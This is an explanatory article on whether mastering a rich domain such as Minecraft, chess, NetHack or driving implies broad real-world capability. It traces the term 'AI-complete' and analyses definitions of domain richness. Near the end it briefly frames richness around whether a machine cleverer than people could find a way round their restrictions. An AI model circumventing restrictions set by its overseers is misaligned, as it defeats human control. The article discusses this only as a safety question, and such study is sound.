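# AI-complete task domains: whether mastering a rich enough domain implies broad real-world capability

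## Chess, Minecraft and the claim about rich domains

An AI-complete domain is a field of activity so varied that a machine competent at everything in it would also be broadly capable in the real world. The term comes from computer science, where a problem is AI-complete if solving it would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. Candidates include computer programming, mathematics and video games such as Minecraft. Whether any domain qualifies matters in practice because researchers mostly test AI systems in confined settings and then have to decide what success there implies about the systems' abilities elsewhere.

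Chess is the usual example of a machine mastering one domain without gaining broad capability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a chess program on an ordinary phone now plays better than any person. The same program cannot book a train ticket or even play draughts. Some researchers had wrongly expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess that well.

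A player who could do anything asked of them in Minecraft could build a recognisable cathedral, wire a working calculator, run a shop on a busy server and teach a newcomer to survive the night. It is hard to imagine that player being useless at everything else. Some people conclude that a game this rich differs in kind from chess, and that a machine with the same range would have to be good at much more than Minecraft. This conclusion is appealing partly because we imagine a human player, who brings a lifetime of other abilities to the game. Whether it holds for a machine is disputed.

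### Three games

*Article 1* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, states the object of chess in a few lines. Two opponents take turns moving pieces on a square board, and White moves first. Each tries to checkmate the other, which means attacking the king so that no legal move can save it. If neither player can possibly do that, the game is a draw. Both players always see the whole position, and there are no dice. On each turn a player picks one move, usually from a few dozen legal ones. A chess engine receives the position as data and returns a move, so it doesn't need to see a board or handle pieces.

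Minecraft, which has sold more than 425 million copies, is played in first person in a landscape of cubes, each a metre across. The game generates terrain from a random starting number, so each new world has different hills, caves and oceans, and a player could walk 30 million blocks from the centre before reaching the edge. The few basic actions include walking, jumping, digging up and placing blocks, hitting things, and combining materials into new items. In survival mode the player gets hungry, and monsters appear in the dark. A crude wooden pickaxe can mine stone, which makes a better pickaxe, and the progression continues through iron to diamond. A player who dies drops everything they were carrying, returns to life at their bed or starting point, and has five minutes to collect the items before they disappear. Creative mode removes hunger and provides nearly unlimited building materials.

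Arguments about Minecraft rely heavily on two other features, redstone and shared servers. Redstone is a material that carries signals along the ground, and players use it to make switches, then logic gates, then machines that calculate. On a shared server, a player meets other people, who may trade, cooperate, lie or destroy the player's house.

Minecraft has no set reward to maximise and no storyline to follow. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced a large set of Minecraft tasks for AI research, gives this as a reason for choosing the game. Minecraft does have a famous optional quest, which is to kill the Ender Dragon. The player must build a portal to a second dimension, collect blaze powder there, and combine it with pearls dropped by creatures called Endermen to make "eyes". The player then uses the eyes to find an underground stronghold and opens a second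 portal there to the dragon's island. After the dragon dies, the credits roll and the game continues as before.

NetHack, which dates from 1987, is older and looks far simpler, with a standard display made of typed characters. A sample screen in the official guidebook, *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* (Raymond and Stephenson, 2015), uses @ for the player's character, dots for floor and B for a bat. The map fills in only as the player explores, and most commands take one or two keystrokes. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a test environment for AI and counted 93 available actions, including eating, kicking and praying. To win, the player must go down through more than 50 randomly generated levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, climb back out, cross five extremely hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this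 ascending. Death is permanent, and the next character starts at the top of a new dungeon.

The game is difficult because its items, monsters and terrain interact. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa's Island, which the hero can reach only across water. Water rusts armour and wipes scrolls blank, and it may hide a kraken that drowns people. Grease on the armour stops the kraken getting a grip, and grease on a bag keeps the scrolls inside dry, but a cursed can of grease coats the hero's hands instead, and their sword slips out. Magic can also freeze the water. Medusa kills with a look, so the hero ties a towel over their eyes or holds up a mirror. Much of the dungeon is hidden, and many events are random. Successful games by experts run to tens of thousands of turns, and a human may need years to get a first win, according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which released a large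 collection of recorded games.

NetHack has a single clear goal, as chess does, and a world that nobody could list in full, as Minecraft does. A domain can therefore have an intricate world without a wide range of goals, so the argument about rich domains needs separate terms for these two properties.

### Domains and agents

Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, defines a domain as "a problem class on which an AI program can be targeted", with chess and driving as examples. This definition works for chess, where the world and the task are defined together, but it is too coarse for Minecraft. A fuller definition specifies an environment, a set of goals, a standard of success and the conditions of access.

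The environment is the world and its rules, without a goal. In Minecraft, it includes how lava flows and which materials a pickaxe requires, but not what a player should try to achieve.

A domain's goal distribution is the set of goals that someone may give an agent there, with a weight for each. In competitive chess, the set contains one goal. For Minecraft, Fan and colleagues wrote or collected more than three thousand, from crafting a gold pickaxe to building a haunted house with a zombie inside. General competence within a domain means success across the whole distribution. Its simplest measure is the sum of w(g) × q(g) over all goals, where w(g) is the weight of goal g, q(g) is the probability that the agent achieves it, and the weights add up to 1. An agent that always achieves Minecraft's best-known goal, killing the dragon, but fails at every other goal scores only that one goal's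 weight, which may be tiny.

A standard of success determines when an agent has achieved a goal. For 1,581 of their goals, Fan and colleagues could write the standard as a function that checks the state of the game world and returns yes or no, for example by checking whether the inventory contains a gold pickaxe. Another 1,560 goals, which they call creative, have no such test. Nobody can write code that recognises a good haunted house, so the judge has to be a person or a model that imitates human judgement. The same goal can also have stricter or looser standards. Küttler and colleagues count one game of NetHack as solved when the character ascends, but they count the environment as solved only when agents can ascend ten times in a row, without retries, in unseen dungeons and with randomly chosen characters. GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026 on its third attempt, and the blogger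 Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The win meets the standard for a game but falls well short of the one for the environment.

Conditions of access are what the agent may use: unlimited practice, saved positions to return to, the game's source code, a programming interface, or only a screen and keys. Küttler and colleagues do not let agents save a game and reload it after a mistake during testing, because that would remove permanent death. Changing the conditions of access can change the problem itself. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model killed the Ender Dragon in 2026 without seeing any images of the game. The agents had to write short programs to act, even to dig, and read the text that came back. The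 interface also gave them the positions of nearby blocks that solid rock would hide from a human player.

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error. As Scientific American describes it, the program identifies actions that tend to bring rewards, repeats those and discards the others. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, and picks up facts, programming and much else in the process. It can serve as an agent when a program carries out its decisions. The two methods are often combined, and where the abilities came from matters more for the argument than which method produced them. A specialist is an agent that its makers built or trained for one domain, like a chess engine. A general agent enters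 the domain with abilities it acquired elsewhere.

### The completeness claim

The completeness claim about a domain can now be put exactly: general competence within the domain implies broad real-world capability.

Broad real-world capability means useful performance on varied, unfamiliar work outside the domain. An agent has it if it can do useful work on a tangled spreadsheet one day and on reorganising a warehouse the next, even if it doesn't match an expert at either. It also doesn't need to use the full range of options in what Arbital calls the real-world "superdomain", which contains all other domains. There, a player can win at chess by pulling funny faces at the opponent, and a robot car can do its job by running a hedge fund and hiring a human driver. Many people do useful work without considering such options. Arbital also points out that a domain can be realistic without being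 broad. An ordinary robot car copes with burst tyres, bad sensors and stray deer, but only by controlling its steering and acceleration.

The trouble is the word "implies", which people use for three different relations.

- On the requirement reading, no agent, however its makers produced it, could be generally competent within the domain without broad real-world capability.
- On the teaching reading, an agent that trains in the domain until it is generally competent there gains broad real-world capability from that training.
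- On the evidence reading, an observer who learns that an agent is generally competent within the domain thereby has good reason to think it broadly capable outside.

In 1940, every strong chess player was a person. Anyone who heard that a stranger playing by post was a master could safely infer that the stranger could also hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn a trade. Strong chess was excellent evidence of broad capability, although nobody supposed that chess had taught the stranger to cook, and chess engines later proved that strong play doesn't require such abilities. The inference worked because all the strong players were people. It became worthless once engines could play as well, even though the rules of chess had not changed.

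For the evidence reading to be true, P(capable | competent) must be high and well above P(capable). How far above depends on how often agents without broad capability succeed anyway. That frequency depends on which agents exist and how people build them, so it can change from year to year. The requirement reading is about every possible agent, so one counterexample refutes it. If the requirement reading is true of a domain, the evidence reading is also true there in its strongest form, because success would prove that an agent is broadly capable.

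Whether a domain requires general ability is also a separate question from whether training in it teaches that ability. Suppose that Minecraft does require general ability. A system that started from nothing and trained only in Minecraft would have to acquire that ability to succeed. A language model that already had the ability might succeed without learning anything useful elsewhere. Or suppose that programmers spent ten years writing a separate routine for each goal on the list by Fan and colleagues. Their program might pass every one and fail at anything off the list, so success on that list would not require general ability. A learning system that worked through the same goals could still acquire skills that carry over to other tasks.

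Advocates of Minecraft as a laboratory for AI have relied on different readings, often without saying which. In *Strong CogSci*, Thomson, Lebiere, Romero and colleagues (2015) wanted a test of human-like intelligence, which fits the evidence reading. They rejected chess as too narrow and proposed that an agent build things in Minecraft with people or other agents, learning as it went. They also wanted to measure how well the agent generalised to new problem domains, so they did not intend to judge it only by what it built. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* fits the teaching reading. It suggests that navigation learned in games could help search-and-rescue robots, and that an AI used to managing many workers could help run a company.

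Other praise for Minecraft supports the completeness claim less than it may seem to. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, called the game an ideal foundation for a research platform in the push towards artificial general intelligence, because of its complex worlds and "infinitely varied game-play". Fan and colleagues went further and argued that generalist agents will not emerge without an environment that allows an unlimited variety of goals. Even if they are right that a rich environment is necessary for producing a generalist, it doesn't follow that success in one implies general ability, as the completeness claim holds. A specialist could still master an environment that is good for training generalists.

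## AI-complete problems: the definition and the record

People applied the idea behind the completeness claim to vision and language long before Minecraft. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used the term in a 1987 doctoral dissertation about programs that daydream. He wrote that daydreaming was "but one more AI-complete problem" and that solving any one problem in AI would let us solve all the others.

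By 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry for "AI-complete", which Yampolskiy quotes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. The entry defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence". Its examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. Both look like self-contained projects, the entry says, but every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context required. Later editors kept that sentence but changed the date, to 1993 in the copy in Bielefeld University's *AI complete* and 1996 in the one at Cool Jargon of the Day. Vision had once seemed much easier. AI Newsletter's *January 2005* repeats the legend that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, gave it to a student as a summer project in 1967.

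In his 1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Shapiro applied the label "AI-complete" to whole areas of research, including language, vision, learning, robotics and problem solving. His best argument is that a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system, because people have written down, or could write down, virtually everything they know, and understanding what they write takes encyclopedic knowledge. His argument for vision is weaker because it depends on reading "interpreting" an image "broadly enough", and almost any task would qualify under a broad enough reading.

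### The analogy with NP-completeness

The term "AI-complete" was modeled on NP-completeness, a concept from the theory of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Theorists consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one quickly.

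Suppose a wedding planner has a list showing which of her 50 guests know each other, and she wants to seat ten people together who all know one another. Checking a proposed table is easy, since ten people form only 45 pairs, but trying every possible table could mean checking more than ten billion. She already has a fast program that finds ten guests who are all strangers. To use it, she makes a new list that links exactly the pairs who don't know each other, and runs the program on that list. Any ten people it finds have no links between them on the new list, so they all know one another. Writing the new list takes 1,225 steps, one for each pair of guests.

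That translation is a reduction. Because it turns the acquaintances problem into the strangers problem, it shows that the strangers problem is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a problem in logic is NP-complete, and in 1972 Richard Karp used chains of reductions to extend the list to 21 problems. A fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

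Showing in the same way that vision is AI-complete would require translating every other AI problem into a problem about images. Shapiro's argument about language instead starts from what a solver would need to know and concludes that the solver would have to be intelligent. This is the requirement reading of the completeness claim, which could be true even if nobody ever found a reduction.

The analogy also breaks down over what counts as hard. Problems that theorists call intractable are thought to be at least as hard for humans as for computers, as Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), whereas the standard AI-complete problems were things a five-year-old does without effort.

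### Putting a person inside the machine

Complexity theorists often reason about an oracle, which *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes as an abstract black box that answers a question, usually in one step. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) use a human as the oracle. Their model counts the work done by both an ordinary computer and a person it can ask questions. Amir wanted to compare AI problems by the effort each one demands from the computer and from the human, according to the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*.

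Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, retell one of Shahaf and Amir's examples, which can be illustrated with tomatoes. A computer has measured the redness of 1,000 tomatoes. Every tomato above a certain redness is ripe, but only the grower can recognize a ripe one by looking. Working alone, the computer has to guess the threshold. The grower could classify every tomato correctly, but she would have to look at all 1,000. It is better for the computer to sort the tomatoes by redness and ask her about the middle one. If that one is ripe, so are all the redder ones. The computer then asks about the middle of those that remain, and by repeating this it can classify all 1,000 with ten questions.

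On this account, problems differ in how much human help they need, rather than being simply AI-complete or not. A clever program can greatly reduce that help without eliminating it. Shahaf and Amir also allowed for people who take time to answer, who are right only with some probability, or who do better when paid. Crouser and colleagues add that real people get tired and bored, and that an oracle, unlike a person, can't ask for more information before answering. Wang (2024), in *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing*, later proposed a machine of the same general kind that consults AI models.

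### Yampolskiy's definition

Yampolskiy wanted a yes-or-no class like NP-complete, and in 2012 he built one on the same idea of a human oracle. His oracle is a function that takes in a string of symbols and returns another string. In the main version, which he calls HumanBest, it can do anything that any human mind can do. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. A problem C is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

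1. C is an AI problem, so the human oracle can solve it.
2. Some polynomial-time algorithm converts any AI problem into C.

A problem is AI-hard if it meets the second condition, whether or not it meets the first. Yampolskiy classes programming as AI-hard because some programming assignments are too hard for any human.

His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer a judge's typed questions as a person would. The oracle produces human-level performance by definition, so it can pass, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition has to hold for any AI problem, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

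1. The problem reaches the oracle as a string, in this case the text of the joke and a request to explain it.
2. The judge types that string as the next question in the test.
3. To pass, the machine has to reply as the human oracle would, and the oracle's reply is a correct explanation.
4. The reply is therefore the solution to the original problem.

The conversion only copies text, which takes time proportional to the text's length, so it runs in polynomial time. Further reductions extend the class, as Karp's did. A program that answers questions at a human level could pass the Turing test, because one could turn each of the judge's remarks into a question. This works only if a question may refer back to earlier ones. If each question had to stand alone, Yampolskiy says, a system such as IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could already do the job. A program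 that understands speech could answer written questions if text-to-speech software read them aloud.

The proof is short because the Turing test already includes every question that anyone could type. This makes the argument nearly circular, since it assumes a machine that can answer anything a human can and concludes roughly the same thing. Karp's reductions, by contrast, were surprising because they connected problems that looked unrelated.

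Step 3 also has a flaw. HumanBest can do whatever the world's best mathematician can do, but a machine taking the Turing test only has to pass for a person. Most people asked to prove a difficult theorem would say they have no idea, so a machine could say the same and still pass without giving the judge a proof. If Yampolskiy required replies at the level of HumanBest, the machine would answer every question like a leading expert in the subject, and the judge would know at once that it was not an ordinary person. He also describes an oracle called HumanAverage, which gives the average answer. The reduction is much more plausible with that oracle, but the class of AI problems shrinks to what an average person can do.

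Yampolskiy uses the same approach to exclude chess, on the grounds that a starting position can hold only a limited amount of information. A rough calculation supports this. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a board can hold at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, or about thirty characters of ordinary text, which is too few for the joke. A larger board would hold more, but it's hard to believe that adding squares would make chess require general intelligence.

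### What the definition still lacks

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, considered AI-completeness "a worthwhile notion even though no-one has proved anything" to be AI-complete. He was writing in 2007, five years before Yampolskiy's paper, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics (McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*). His candidate for an AI-complete problem was deciding whether any given sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is valid. A machine that could do this, and could also find examples for sentences stating that something exists, could solve any problem that people can state in that language. But no program can decide validity in every case. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem was AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if humans could compute things that no machine can. If neither people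 nor machines can do a task, it can't be used to test whether a machine has caught up with people.

NP-completeness is defined in terms of an exact class of problems, and AI has never had such a class. Yampolskiy's class consists of whatever people can do, so it grows whenever somebody learns to do something new. AI problems also have no obvious measure of input size, the n that complexity theory uses to describe how difficulty grows. Length doesn't seem to work, because a sonnet is harder to write than a shopping list of the same length. Without such a measure, it isn't clear what it would mean for the difficulty of writing a sonnet to grow as a polynomial.

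Proofs of hardness are missing too. The closest substitute is a definition from the inventors of the CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Yampolskiy reports that they defined an AI problem as hard if no current program solves it and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution". He remarks that this makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus. Useful reductions between real AI problems are also scarce. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* observes that even a perfect solution to a standard problem, such as sorting inputs into categories, would not obviously help with closely adjacent problems.

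A formula in logic either has a solution or doesn't, but Shapiro points out that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can't be any for programs either.

Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, proposed a looser definition in the same exchange. A problem is AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it could also produce a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence. This definition concerns what engineers have learned to build, so a domain could meet it even if the agent that masters it can do nothing else. Noughts and crosses fails Chow's test because knowing how to build a perfect player gives no clue how to build a machine that produces original mathematics.

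In practice, people rarely use the term in any of these exact senses. Alex_Altair and Costanza R (2012) note in *AI-Complete* that it mostly conveys how hard a problem seems. Calling a problem AI-complete still implies that nobody will solve it with a system that can do little else, and there are now several decades of such predictions to check.

### Chess and Go

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence and would not be exclusively a chess player. He suggested that it might well turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

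Deep Blue met Hofstadter's standard, but it was a specialized chess program that could not discuss poetry. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Its success is a good test of the AI-complete label because Hofstadter had named the whole task and a clear standard.

The mistake was to assume that chess had to be played the way people play it, by using ideas. Chow illustrates this with endgame tables, in which computers have worked out the best move in every position with a few pieces left. Some positions with king, queen and knight against king, rook, bishop and knight can be won only with several hundred perfect moves. The smallest slip on almost any of them allows a draw, and the reasons the right moves work are "completely inscrutable". The tables also overturned parts of established theory. People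 had thought that a king and queen could often only draw against a king and two bishops, but in fact the queen nearly always wins. Play at this level may involve no ideas, only an enormous amount of checking, which computers do well.

The next candidate was Go. Shipman said in 2007 that if any existing game with formal rules was AI-complete, Go was. Chow agreed that Go was a stronger candidate than chess, because the best programs were "still hopelessly bad" and the techniques that had worked in chess did not seem to carry over. But he didn't believe Go was AI-complete, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is.

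In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. AlphaGo could only play Go, which showed that Go, like chess, can be mastered without broad capability. By Chow's standard, however, the result is less one-sided, because a successor, AlphaZero, used a single learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, with a separately trained network for each. The method was far more general than the programs it produced, but it still depended on exact rules and practically unlimited practice games, neither of which is available for writing a novel.

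### Translation, CAPTCHAs and the Turing test

The classic argument that translation needs general knowledge dates from 1960, when the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen." A child has been looking for his toy box, so the pen must be a playpen. A translator can't learn that from a dictionary and has to know how big boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Shipman later proposed a test: a computer translates any English text into Chinese, and a panel of erudite bilinguals grades the translation for accuracy and quality. He thought a computer that scored as well as a top human translator had "probably achieved AI-completeness".

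Useful translation came long before any program met that standard. From the 2000s, programs with no knowledge of playpens produced readable versions of news stories and web pages from statistics on how people had translated similar phrases. In 2005, AI Newsletter suggested that the probable AI-complete problem was translation of literary quality, not approximate translation of web pages. Large language models later handled the playpen example easily, and they can also write programs, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. Specialised programs were therefore enough for rough translation, while good translation of difficult texts came largely from systems that were already general, which is more or less what the label "AI-complete" predicts. This doesn't prove that those systems needed to be general. If someone trained a small model on a large model's translations, and it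 translated just as well but could do nothing else, that would seriously weaken Bar-Hillel's argument.

CAPTCHAs relied on the supposed difficulty of machine vision to block automated programs. The usual kind showed a line of warped letters that a person could read and a program could not. Chow called reading them a halfway plausible candidate for an AI-complete problem, and Shipman cited Hofstadter's view that recognising letters across the infinite variety of possible typefaces is arbitrarily hard. Spammers got past CAPTCHAs by paying people in developing countries to solve them. They were doing this before Yampolskiy formally defined the human oracle, and he lists the practice among the systems that already relied on humans for supposedly AI-complete work. In 2014 Google researchers reported that a neural network designed to read house numbers in street photographs could read the hardest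 category of distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

A narrow method had succeeded again, but on a narrower problem than Hofstadter's. The CAPTCHA inventors define a problem as a set of puzzles with a probability of drawing each one, and a program solves it by answering a high enough share of the puzzles it draws. A website's puzzles all come from one program that bends letters in a few ways, so a network can learn to read them without being able to read a new typeface.

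The Turing test was supposed to be immune to such tricks. In the foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes it as a conversation-stopper, meant to convince sceptics that anything able to pass could think. *Turing's Dream and the Knowledge Challenge* (Schubert, 2006) describes a machine that we could talk with just like a person and that would therefore be at least our intellectual equal. Shipman said the test was practically the definition of AI-complete.

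In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and ignorance, and each conversation lasted five minutes. These conditions lowered the standard, and few researchers thought otherwise. A 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen is harder to dismiss. Their judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time, again for five minutes, and then said which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a particular personality, and 36% of the time when it didn't.

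GPT-4.5 passed the test only with the instructions, which added nothing to what it knew or could work out. A short chat evidently measures manner at least as much as intellect, even though the test seemed to give the right result for GPT-4.5, a general system by any ordinary measure. Schubert had in mind a much longer test, in which the judge could return the next day and ask about a plan that the judge and the system had made together.

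### Driving

Self-driving is the most instructive case because work on it is still under way. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had repeatedly promised self-driving cars, said in a 2022 interview that full self-driving had turned out to require solving "real-world AI". Many engineers agreed with him on that point. Staying in a lane is fairly easy, but a driver eventually encounters a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress in the road.

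By 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

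These two facts are compatible. Suppose that one mile in a million presents something the designers never planned for. A car that failed on every such mile would still handle 99.9999% of its miles correctly, and could easily have fewer crashes than people, who sometimes drive drunk or look at their phones. Over 270 million miles, it would also do something baffling 270 times. We can therefore learn very little from an average about how the car handles rare cases, even though the argument was about those cases.

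A human driver who comes across cones, parked patrol cars and a line of stopped traffic can see that someone wants everybody to wait. That takes knowledge about people, which has little to do with steering. Such cases support Musk's claim, but less strongly than they seem to, because human drivers also wander into closed roads, and a specialist system could be trained on closures once its makers knew they were a problem. For the claim to hold, new kinds of surprise must keep turning up faster than engineers can deal with the old ones, and one bad week on a freeway isn't enough evidence to establish that.

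Waymo's cars can also send a question to remote staff when the software has trouble interpreting a scene. The staff can identify what is in the scene or suggest a way through, but they don't steer. This is almost exactly the machine Shahaf and Amir described, which does most of the work itself and occasionally consults a person. Their measure would track how many questions the cars send per thousand miles and whether that number is falling toward zero.

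Waymo has refuted one version of the claim that driving is AI-complete. A system built for driving, with occasional human advice, can be much safer than people on average without general intelligence. Waymo's record doesn't show that a specialist system can do the different task of driving anywhere a competent person can, in whatever circumstances turn up and with nobody to ask.

### Moving the goalposts

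A sceptic will object that whenever a machine solves a problem people called AI-complete, they decide the real problem was something slightly harder. If the label is withdrawn every time a problem is solved, no result could count against it. Shapiro described this pattern well before driverless taxis, writing that the field "is left with only its failures". James Slagle's program SAINT counted as AI when it did symbolic integration at the level of a first-year calculus student. Once better programs were on sale, many people stopped regarding them as products of AI research.

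The usual reply is that the claim was only about solving the whole problem. This is true for some of those who made it. The Jargon File's standard was seeing as well as a human, and Shipman's was translating arbitrary texts as well as a top-rank translator. Both standards were set before any machine came near them, so a program that reads some warped letters or produces a passable translation of a news story doesn't refute either claim.

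Redefining chess mastery does not rescue the claim that it implies general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote about successful play, and Hofstadter about beating anyone. A machine met both standards and was no use for anything else. Adding now that real chess mastery includes being bored by chess would change the standard after a machine had met it.

Driving falls somewhere between the two. People said early on that the rare cases were the hard part, so they can legitimately still say so. But no one can test a system against "whatever circumstances turn up". Anyone who still thinks driving is AI-complete should say now how many miles without help, on what roads and with what failure rate, would change their mind.

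## What makes a domain rich

People who call Minecraft rich have in mind a contrast like the one between driving and chess. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen in a game, but nobody can list in advance everything that might happen on a road. To support the completeness claim, a measure of richness must rank Minecraft above chess and also give some reason to think that an agent needs broad ability to succeed in the richer domain.

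### Size

The obvious measure of a domain's richness is its size. For a board game, this can mean the number of legal positions or the number of possible games, which is far larger because players can reach the same position by many routes. Tromp estimates in *John's Chess Playground* that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A common estimate for the number of games is bᵈ, where b is the number of legal moves on a typical turn and d is the number of turns in a typical game. Claude Shannon cautiously applied this method to chess in 1950, assuming about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and 40 pairs in a game, which gives 1,000⁴⁰ or 10¹²⁰ games.

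Go is much bigger on both counts. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷², possible arrangements, according to MathWorld. Only about 1.2% of these are legal, because every group of stones must have an empty point next to it. That leaves roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Tromp calculated the exact number in January 2016. With about 250 possible moves per turn and 211 turns in a game, the number of possible games is around 10⁵⁰⁵.

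Go has more than 10¹²⁵ times as many positions as chess. This made it harder for engineers, who needed another 19 years after Deep Blue to build a program that could beat a top player. But that program, AlphaGo, was as narrow as a chess engine.

The number of possible games is a poor guide to a game's difficulty. Go on a 2×2 board is trivial, with only 57 legal positions, yet it has 386,356,909,593 possible games. Most of the 10¹²⁰ games of chess contain moves that no sensible player would consider. The forum post *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking* estimates that about 10⁴⁰ remain after excluding those with obvious blunders.

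Nim shows that a game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to master. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Aviezri Fraenkel (2006) observes that nim of moderate size has more moves than chess, yet a very easy winning strategy. With 50 heaps of up to 999 counters each, there are 10¹⁵⁰ positions. To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. If any count is odd, at least one move will make them all even, and that is a winning move.

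Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 counters, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Cutting the heap of 3 down to 1 (001) makes every column even. Any move the opponent makes next will leave at least one column odd, and the player can make every column even again until no counters are left. Fraenkel (1996), in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*, mentions another game that takes an astronomical number of moves to finish, although the winner can play at random until near the end.

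### Computational hardness

Nim is easy because one rule solves every position. Complexity theory can offer some evidence about whether chess has such a rule, but only for a generalised version of the game, because an ordinary chessboard is fixed at 64 squares. Theorists study chess on an n × n board with more pieces, and ask how the work of finding the winner from a given position grows with n.

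In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time, meaning that the number of steps may double, or worse, each time the input grows slightly. "Complete" means the same as it does for NP, but theorists only suspect that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. In *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn describe EXPTIME-completeness as one of the few true lower bounds in the theory, because it implies that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) dates the proof of EXPTIME-completeness to 1983 for Go and 1984 for draughts.

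The theorem has little bearing on the game people play. A table with the best move for each of the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions in ordinary chess would answer any question about the game in one look-up, so in the theory's terms the game is trivial, even though nobody could build the table. The theorem also concerns the hardest positions on enormous boards, and it leaves out the rule that lets players claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Generalised draughts is just as hard by this measure, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved the ordinary eight-by-eight game, showing that perfect play leads to a draw.

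Fraenkel concludes only that chess is unlikely to have an easy strategy like the one for nim. That seems right, but it doesn't support the completeness claim. Hardness measures how much work a solver has to do, not how many kinds of work, and a chess engine does an enormous amount of one kind.

### Yudkowsky's definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, came to richness through a question about safety: when can people be sure that a machine cleverer than they are won't find a way round their restrictions? His answer depends on the domain. A domain is rich, relative to a given intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

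1. The space of possible strategies is too large and irregular for that intelligence to search for all the best ones.
2. The known rules don't make it easy to set absolute limits on what might happen, or on which goals a player could achieve.

Noughts and crosses fails both conditions. It has only 5,478 legal positions, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Giant nim is large but perfectly regular, so it fails the first condition. Chess meets the first but fails the second, because a player with only a king left cannot checkmate, however ingenious they are.

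Some accounts define richness more loosely. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer on a related idea, requires only one of the two conditions, which makes chess rich. But chess can be mastered without broad capability, so any argument for the completeness claim that relies on richness must define it as requiring both conditions.

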